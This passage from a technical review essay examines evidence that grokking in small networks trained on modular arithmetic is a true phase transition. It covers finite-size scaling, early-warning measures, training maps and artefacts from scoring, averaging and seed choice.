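Truong also reports that all the successful networks converge to the same accuracy, 97.45% on average with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, regardless of modulus or weight decay. However, a run counted as successful only once its test accuracy passed 95%. Accuracies spread evenly between 95% and 100% would average 97.5% with a standard deviation of 1.44 points, so the criterion for success could produce this result by itself.

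The paper does examine how size affects the delay before grokking, using seven primes from 23 to 97. The delay fell roughly as p^(−1.39), whereas the original theory had predicted an increase as p². Truong revised the formula to fit. The sharpness of the change is a separate question, which the paper leaves untested because it uses the same τ for every modulus.

### What happens as the task grows

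Finite-size scaling is the standard way to tell a transition from a crossover. Researchers repeat an experiment at several sizes and check whether the change sharpens around one fixed point, as a transition requires. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to modular addition, treating the modulus as the size and varying the share of the addition table used for training. The main sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training shares, with 50 seeds for each combination, or 6,500 networks. A second sweep covered the transition region in more detail, with six primes up to 397.

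As an order parameter they chose a measure of how concentrated the network's activations are on held-out sums:

m = log(variation along the five strongest directions / variation along all the others).

The measure m is 0 when the five strongest directions account for half the variation, and about 4.6 when they account for 99%. It doesn't use accuracy or require the network to have learned waves.

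They then applied three tests. In the first, m rose more steeply with the training share for larger primes. The second used the ratio

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets are averages over seeds. At a true transition, curves of U for different sizes should all cross at about the same point. They crossed at a training share of about 0.39 in the main sweep and 0.42 in the closer one, with no significant drift as p grew.

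The third test was whether the largest variation between seeds keeps growing with size, as it should in a transition, or levels off, as it should in a crossover. A growing power law fitted better than a curve that levels off. If each fit used one value per prime, the reported difference means that the levelling-off curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's in the main sweep and 16 times in the closer one. Similar sweeps for subtraction and multiplication led to the same conclusion, with boundaries at somewhat different training shares.

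It is less clear whether the transition is first-order or continuous. Suppose that a fifth of the networks have some large value of m and the rest have m = 0. Then U is 1 − 1/(3 × 0.2), or −0.67. Bi and colleagues obtained the same value when they extrapolated the lowest values of U in the closer sweep to infinite size, which could indicate two coexisting states. But in that case the values of m from different seeds should form two groups, and they formed only one. The main sweep had given a value near zero, which is more typical of a continuous transition. The researchers leave the question open.

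This study is much stronger evidence than a steep curve at a single size, because it could have failed at each step. However, its fixed boundary is hard to reconcile with other results. Nanda and colleagues' networks with p = 113 generalised from 30% of the table, and the networks that Varma and colleagues found near the critical dataset size were trained on only 12–16% of it. Yuandong Tian's theory and the parallelogram count both imply that the required share falls as the modulus grows. It should fall about fivefold between p = 53 and p = 397, but Bi and colleagues found no such decrease.

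One possible reason is that their boundary marks where activations become concentrated, which need not be where generalisation becomes possible. Another is that every network could train for at most 40,000 steps on batches of 512 sums. With 40% of the table, this allows about 18,000 passes at p = 53 but only about 325 at p = 397. Some of the larger networks may therefore have been far from equilibrium, and longer runs might move the boundary to smaller training shares. Repeating the closer sweep with a fixed number of passes, or plotting the results against the number of sums divided by p log p, would test both the fixed boundary and the evidence for a transition.

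The outcome may also depend on the order parameter. Using the three strongest directions instead of five led to the same conclusion, but using ten weakened it. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared weight norm as the order parameter for a two-layer network trained on modular addition. It treats training time and weight decay as the two variables, and borrows methods that physicists use to describe one system at different scales. The weight norm is easy to measure, but it is a doubtful indicator of which algorithm the network is using, because it falls during grokking in some networks and rises in others.

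### Does the path back differ from the path there?

Hysteresis would be more direct evidence of a first-order transition. A system with two wells can stay in one for a while after the other becomes deeper, so it switches at one point when a condition is slowly raised and at another when the condition is lowered again. To test for this in modular addition, researchers could gradually enlarge a memorising network's training set until the network generalises, then shrink the set until the network memorises again.

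*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) credits Rubin and colleagues with demonstrating hysteresis, but the main text of their paper contains no such test. A result from Varma and colleagues is closer to hysteresis. Networks that had already learned the whole addition table needed to train on at most about half as many sums to keep a given test accuracy as a network starting from random weights needed to reach it. The outcome therefore depended on the network's history, as in hysteresis.

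Slow training could produce the same gap, since a network may not have had time to leave its old solution. Varying the speed of the sweep would help separate the two explanations. If slow training is the only cause, the gap between the two switching points should close steadily as the network trains for more steps at each size. If there are two wells, the gap should close far more slowly, and more slowly still for a larger modulus, because the barrier between the wells grows with system size.

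## How are phases detected, and when is a jump an artefact?

Researchers usually infer a change of algorithm from a quantity that changes at some point in training or at some setting. What the change shows depends on what they had to know before they could compute that quantity:

| Knowledge needed beforehand | Example | What a change in it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The finished algorithm | Restricted and excluded loss | How far the known circuit has formed |
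| A list of candidate algorithms | Reference predictors such as ridge regression | Which candidate fits best, even if the network runs none of them |
| Nothing about the algorithm | Weight norm, learning coefficient | That something changed, but not what |

Any of these quantities can also jump for reasons unrelated to the algorithm, such as how answers are scored or how runs are averaged.

### The problem of hindsight

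Restricted and excluded loss depend on the key frequencies of the finished network, so researchers compute them from saved checkpoints after training. The measures work for explaining a transition, but they can't predict when one will happen. Researchers also can't use them to count false alarms, because a network that never generalises has no finished algorithm from which to build the measures.

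In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that nearly all evidence for early warnings of phase transitions is retrospective. Researchers can measure the learning coefficient without knowing the network's algorithm, but the evidence for it is also retrospective because they have so far matched its changes to events they had already found.

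In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) try to predict whether a network will grok, though not when, using only the learning curve from the first few epochs. They measure the curve's slow oscillations with a Fourier transform, and if certain oscillations appear, they expect the network to grok after much longer training.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, try to predict the time as well. They calculate the effective rank of the activations just before the output layer, using each direction's share of the total variation, and put it on a scale from 0 to 1:

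H = ln(effective rank) / ln d,

where d is the number of directions. H is 1 for an even spread and 0 if one direction has all the variation. In ten transformers trained on addition modulo 97, H fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 by the time test accuracy reached 99%, at step 14,360 on average. With 128 directions, that is like going from 44 equally strong directions to 19. Their formula for the number of steps left is

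245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65,

so an H of 0.75 means about 9,700 more steps.

The formula, fitted to nine runs and applied to the tenth, had an average error of only 3.2%. But this error was measured at the last step before generalisation, when answering "now" would have been almost perfect. The estimated error for a single forecast, plus or minus 6,000 steps, is more informative, and it is large compared with an average of 14,360. The comparison of seven predictors also left out the number of steps already taken. A rough calculation from the reported spread of grokking times suggests that this number alone would explain about half the variation in the remaining time, about as much as H does. The formula is also based only on runs that grokked, whereas in simpler networks without attention, H fell but the networks never generalised.

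*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) uses the curvature of the loss instead. The method takes a training step on one batch of examples and then on another, returns to the starting weights, and takes the steps in the opposite order. If the slope of the loss were the same everywhere nearby, both orders would lead to the same weights. The measure is the distance between the two end points, divided by the sizes of the two steps.

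Xu tested the measure on two tasks outside arithmetic: translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The measure rose sharply before generalisation in all 15 of the bracket runs that generalised and in 11 of the 12 command runs that did. At the slowest learning rates, however, it rose within the first 3–5% of the time to generalisation, so it was little help in predicting when the network would generalise. Xu's formula for the command task puts the warning time at 0.149 × t^1.18 steps, where t is the step at which the network generalises. For any t above about 39,000, the formula gives a warning time longer than t itself, which is impossible, and the slowest run took about 115,000 steps.

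Xu also reports no false positives, on the grounds that none of the six control runs generalised. But a false positive would be a control run in which the measure rose anyway, so the false-positive rate depends on how many of the six showed a rise.

Even the timing of a transition depends on the criterion. In one bracket run, accuracy first passed 98% at step 900 but didn't stay above 98% for three checks in a row until step 11,900. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a related problem in which a simple model can learn the useful feature almost fully while leftovers from fitting irrelevant inputs still keep test accuracy below the chosen threshold.

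### A map of training

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, divide training into stages without assuming any algorithm. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train the same network with many seeds (40 for each arithmetic task) and save checkpoints.
2. Reduce each checkpoint to 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size, spread and sparsity, and put these on a common scale.
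3. Fit a hidden Markov model to the sequences. This model assumes that every checkpoint belongs to one of a few unseen states, that each state has its own typical statistics, and that the next state depends only on the current one.
4. Choose the number of states with a criterion that rewards a good fit to held-out runs and penalises extra states.
5. Draw the states as points and the moves between them as arrows, labelled with the statistics that matter most. Hu and colleagues call the result a training map.

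For modular addition, they repeated the set-up with p = 113. For sparse parity, they trained a small network to find the three inputs that matter out of 40. The maps have six states each, with arbitrary numbers:

| Task | Fast route | Slow routes | Weight norm on leaving the first state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 1 → 3 | 1 → 2 → 3 and 1 → 5 → 2 → 3 | Falls by 1.68 standard deviations on the fast route, and by 0.59 (to state 2) or 2.08 (to state 5) on the slow ones |
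| Sparse parity | 2 → 5 | 2 → 0 → 5 | Falls on the fast route, rises on the slow one |

Of the three addition routes, the one through states 5 and 2 was the slowest. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and runs that spend longer in it tend to generalise later. States 2 and 5 are detours for addition, and state 0 is one for parity.

The share of time spent in each state explained 98% of the variation in generalisation time for addition and 96% for parity. Hu and colleagues point out that this isn't a forecast, because it uses the whole run. The figures may also be high partly because a run that generalises late will spend more of its time in the states before generalisation.

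The forks seem to reflect something real about training. When the team added layer normalisation (which rescales activations to a standard size) and used smaller batches, the addition network learned about 30 times faster, and its map became a single line. An image classifier's map was a line until the team removed two components that stabilise training. It then forked into two branches, one that took 3,530 steps on average and one that took 7,260.

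It is much less clear that the states are phases. A hidden Markov model divides any training run into discrete states, whether or not the run has real boundaries. For two image classifiers that learned smoothly, it found five and six states, about as many as for modular addition. The number of states also depends on the method. For modular addition, a hidden Markov model that used only the weight norm found 15 states, and a clustering method that ignores the order of checkpoints found 16, the most it was allowed.

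The states also don't match the known changes in the addition network, which memorises its training sums entirely within state 1. The 14 statistics leave out the embedding, where the circles are. Two networks with different algorithms could easily have similar weight norms, so even a real boundary between states doesn't necessarily separate algorithmic phases.

One could test the states by fitting a model whose hidden state varies continuously and checking whether it predicts held-out runs better than the hidden Markov model does. Another test would be to fit the hidden Markov model to artificial curves that are known to be smooth. Until someone runs such tests, the maps are probably most useful for finding unusual runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) used them this way on fifty language-model training runs. Nearly all the maps were lines, and forks appeared only for two outlying seeds of one model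 size.

### When scoring creates the jump

Suppose a network writes ten-digit answers, and its accuracy on each digit rises steadily. If errors on different digits are independent, the share of answers with every digit right is the per-digit accuracy to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per digit | Answers with all ten digits right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
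| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

Per-digit accuracy, in the first column, rises by ten points each time, but nearly nine-tenths of the rise in the second column comes after per-digit accuracy reaches 80%. A graph of the second column would therefore appear to show a sudden jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that scores of this kind explain many "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear suddenly as language models got larger. According to Barez and colleagues, later work supports this for some abilities but not all, because researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous scores, the loss on single examples and internal representations. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) tests this directly in BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words. During training, BERT's attention abruptly begins to link grammatically related words, and its scores on grammar tests also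 rise sharply. Both changes stayed sharp when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous measures: the amount of attention on the right word and the relative probability of the grammatical sentence.

In grokking, the test loss also drops suddenly, even though the wave circuit forms gradually beforehand. Because the loss is a continuous measure, the jump isn't just an artefact of scoring. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues more generally that a surprising jump is a reason to look for better measures of the steady progress underneath.

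That advice has a limit, because a suitable transformation can make almost any rising curve look smoother or steeper. In the example with ten digits, the logarithm of the exact score is ten times the logarithm of the per-digit accuracy, so it has no late jump. One smooth measure therefore doesn't prove that a change was gradual. To prefer one measure over another, researchers need a reason besides the shapes of the curves, such as evidence that the network depends on the quantity measured.

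### Averages and time axes

An average over seeds can hide a jump. In five runs by Truong and colleagues, grokking occurred at times ranging from step 9,200 to step 26,500. Even if accuracy in every run had gone from 0 to 100% in a single step, the average would have climbed in five stages spread over 17,300 steps. An average over examples can also hide jumps. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which a language model learns many skills abruptly but at different times, so its total loss falls smoothly. To find such skills, researchers can group examples whose losses drop together.

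Summarising results over seeds can also create a sharp boundary. Suppose the share of seeds that generalise rises smoothly from 40% to 60% across a phase diagram. If each point is coloured by its most common outcome, the diagram shows a sharp line where the share crosses 50%. Bi and colleagues coloured one of their diagrams for p = 113 this way, although their main tests for a transition don't rely on it. Plotting the share of successful seeds at each point avoids this artefact.

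Researchers can also create a false jump by aligning noisy runs at the moment each first passes a threshold and then averaging them. Every run is below the threshold just before that moment and above it when the moment arrives, so the average jumps there even if the underlying improvement is slow.

How sudden a change looks depends just as much on the time axis. The best-known graph by Power and colleagues has a logarithmic axis, so the main rise, from step 100,000 to step one million, is only as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000 and looks fairly sudden. On a linear axis, the rise would fill 90% of the graph, and the memorisation stage would shrink to a vertical line at the left edge. Early in training, a logarithmic axis stretches out rapid changes, so they look more gradual.

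A linear axis isn't neutral either, because the number of steps a change takes depends on the learning rate. A rise that lasts 1,000 steps is abrupt if it starts at step 50,000 but not if it starts at step 500. In *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024) therefore fit a curve to the accuracy and report the sharpness of the rise in both absolute and relative terms. Widely spaced checkpoints can also hide changes. When Xu retrained two networks with more frequent checkpoints, a measure that had seemed to fall steadily turned out to oscillate.

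### Seeds and coverage

Ootani tested how far single runs can mislead, using a transformer with only 11,856 parameters. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained it on arithmetic modulo 10 or less and counted a run as successful if its accuracy on unseen problems ever reached 70%. The delay between fitting and generalising was short in these runs, so they mainly show whether a network generalises, not how abruptly. Three early findings did not hold up:

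| Early finding | Result of further runs |
|---|---|
| The network can't learn ab + cd modulo 10 | It learned the task in all five runs with 40% of the possible inputs in training |
| Using more processor threads lowers the success rate from 95% to 55% | 74 of 300 seeds succeeded with one thread and 81 with four |
| A graphics processor lowers the success rate from 95% to 45% | 86 of 100 seeds succeeded on an ordinary processor and 85 on a graphics processor |

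The number of threads affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds the sums. This changed the outcome for 49 of the 300 seeds. Of these, 28 succeeded only with four threads and 21 only with one. Switching to a graphics processor changed the outcome for 19 of 100. So rounding can determine whether a particular seed generalises while leaving the overall rate about the same. Someone comparing two single runs could easily mistake such a change for an effect of the setting.

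In the first of the three findings, the network failed on ab + cd because the training set contained only about 8% of the possible inputs. Ootani describes all three findings as seed confounds, but this network failed with all ten seeds, so more seeds would not have helped.

This share, called coverage, is a separate confound. For ab + cd, networks began to succeed at about 10% coverage modulo 7 but needed 20–40% modulo 10. At 20% coverage, all ten networks succeeded modulo 8, but only four did modulo 10. At 30%, all ten succeeded with either modulus. A researcher who tested only at 20% coverage might conclude that the network has an algorithm for one modulus and not for the other.

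Differences in coverage can also make a change in method look like a new ability. Ootani compared one network trained on 160 examples of ab + cd modulo 10 with a pair of networks, one trained on 80 products and the other on 80 sums. With a weight decay of 0.1, the pair succeeded in all ten runs and the single network in none. But the 160 examples cover 1.6% of the full problem's 10,000 inputs, while each set of 80 covers 80% of its 100-entry table. The single network still failed every time when it was also trained to write out the intermediate results for the same 160 examples, so the difference came from coverage rather than the extra instruction.

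In Ootani's tests of weight decay on simple addition modulo 10, a network could meet the 70% criterion by memorising its training sums and learning only that a + b equals b + a. The training set covered 80% of the table, so about 73% of the unseen sums should have had their mirror image in training. Raising the criterion to 80% lowered the best success rate from 90% to 70%.

A success rate measured over ten seeds is uncertain by about 15 to 30 percentage points either way, so seven successes against four is weak evidence of a difference. Ootani recommends reporting rates over many seeds, keeping the hardware and thread count fixed, and comparing settings seed by seed.

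### Do several measures make a better case?

If several quantities change at the same time, a scoring artefact seems less likely. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) relies on this argument. Its 3.6-million-parameter model learned to generate Shakespearean text one character at a time. In averages over five seeds, correct words became longer, the variety of misspelt words peaked, and two statistics of word counts changed around epochs 230–250, while the loss curves stayed smooth.

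But all of these measures come from the same generated text, and some are closely tied. One measure is the dispersion, the variance of a count divided by its mean. Hong and Hong counted correct and incorrect words in windows of 21 words. If both counts use the same windows, as the description suggests, they always add up to 21. If each word is also correct with probability q, independently of the others, the dispersion is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

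This is essentially the "dispersion flip" that Hong and Hong present as a sign of the transition, and a smooth improvement in spelling would produce it. Smooth improvement wouldn't explain the brief kink they report at epochs 230–250, so something may well have happened then. A measure taken from the weights or activations would be better evidence of a transition than another statistic of the same text.

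Even separate measures can change together without one causing the other. For example, effective rank falls as networks generalise, but limiting the rank from the start didn't make them generalise sooner. Interventions are therefore more informative about causes than finding more measures that change together.

### What a claim should pass

The necessary checks depend on what is being claimed:

| Claim | Checks |
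|---|---|
| The change is sudden | It appears in individual runs with closely spaced checkpoints and in a continuous measure, and a smooth curve fits worse |
| It happens at a particular time or setting | Researchers fixed the criterion beforehand, accuracy stays above it, and the result holds over many seeds with coverage kept constant |
| The network changes its algorithm | Removing the proposed circuit has different effects before and after the change |
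| A measure gives early warning | With its threshold already fixed, it works on new runs, including some that never generalise, and beats a forecast from the step count |
| It is a phase transition in the physical sense | The change sharpens around one point as the task grows |

The early-warning check would take little compute for modular addition. Researchers could set the threshold using ten runs, then record a forecast for each of the next hundred while the network is still memorising. Some of those hundred runs should use too little training data for the network to generalise, so that researchers can count false alarms.
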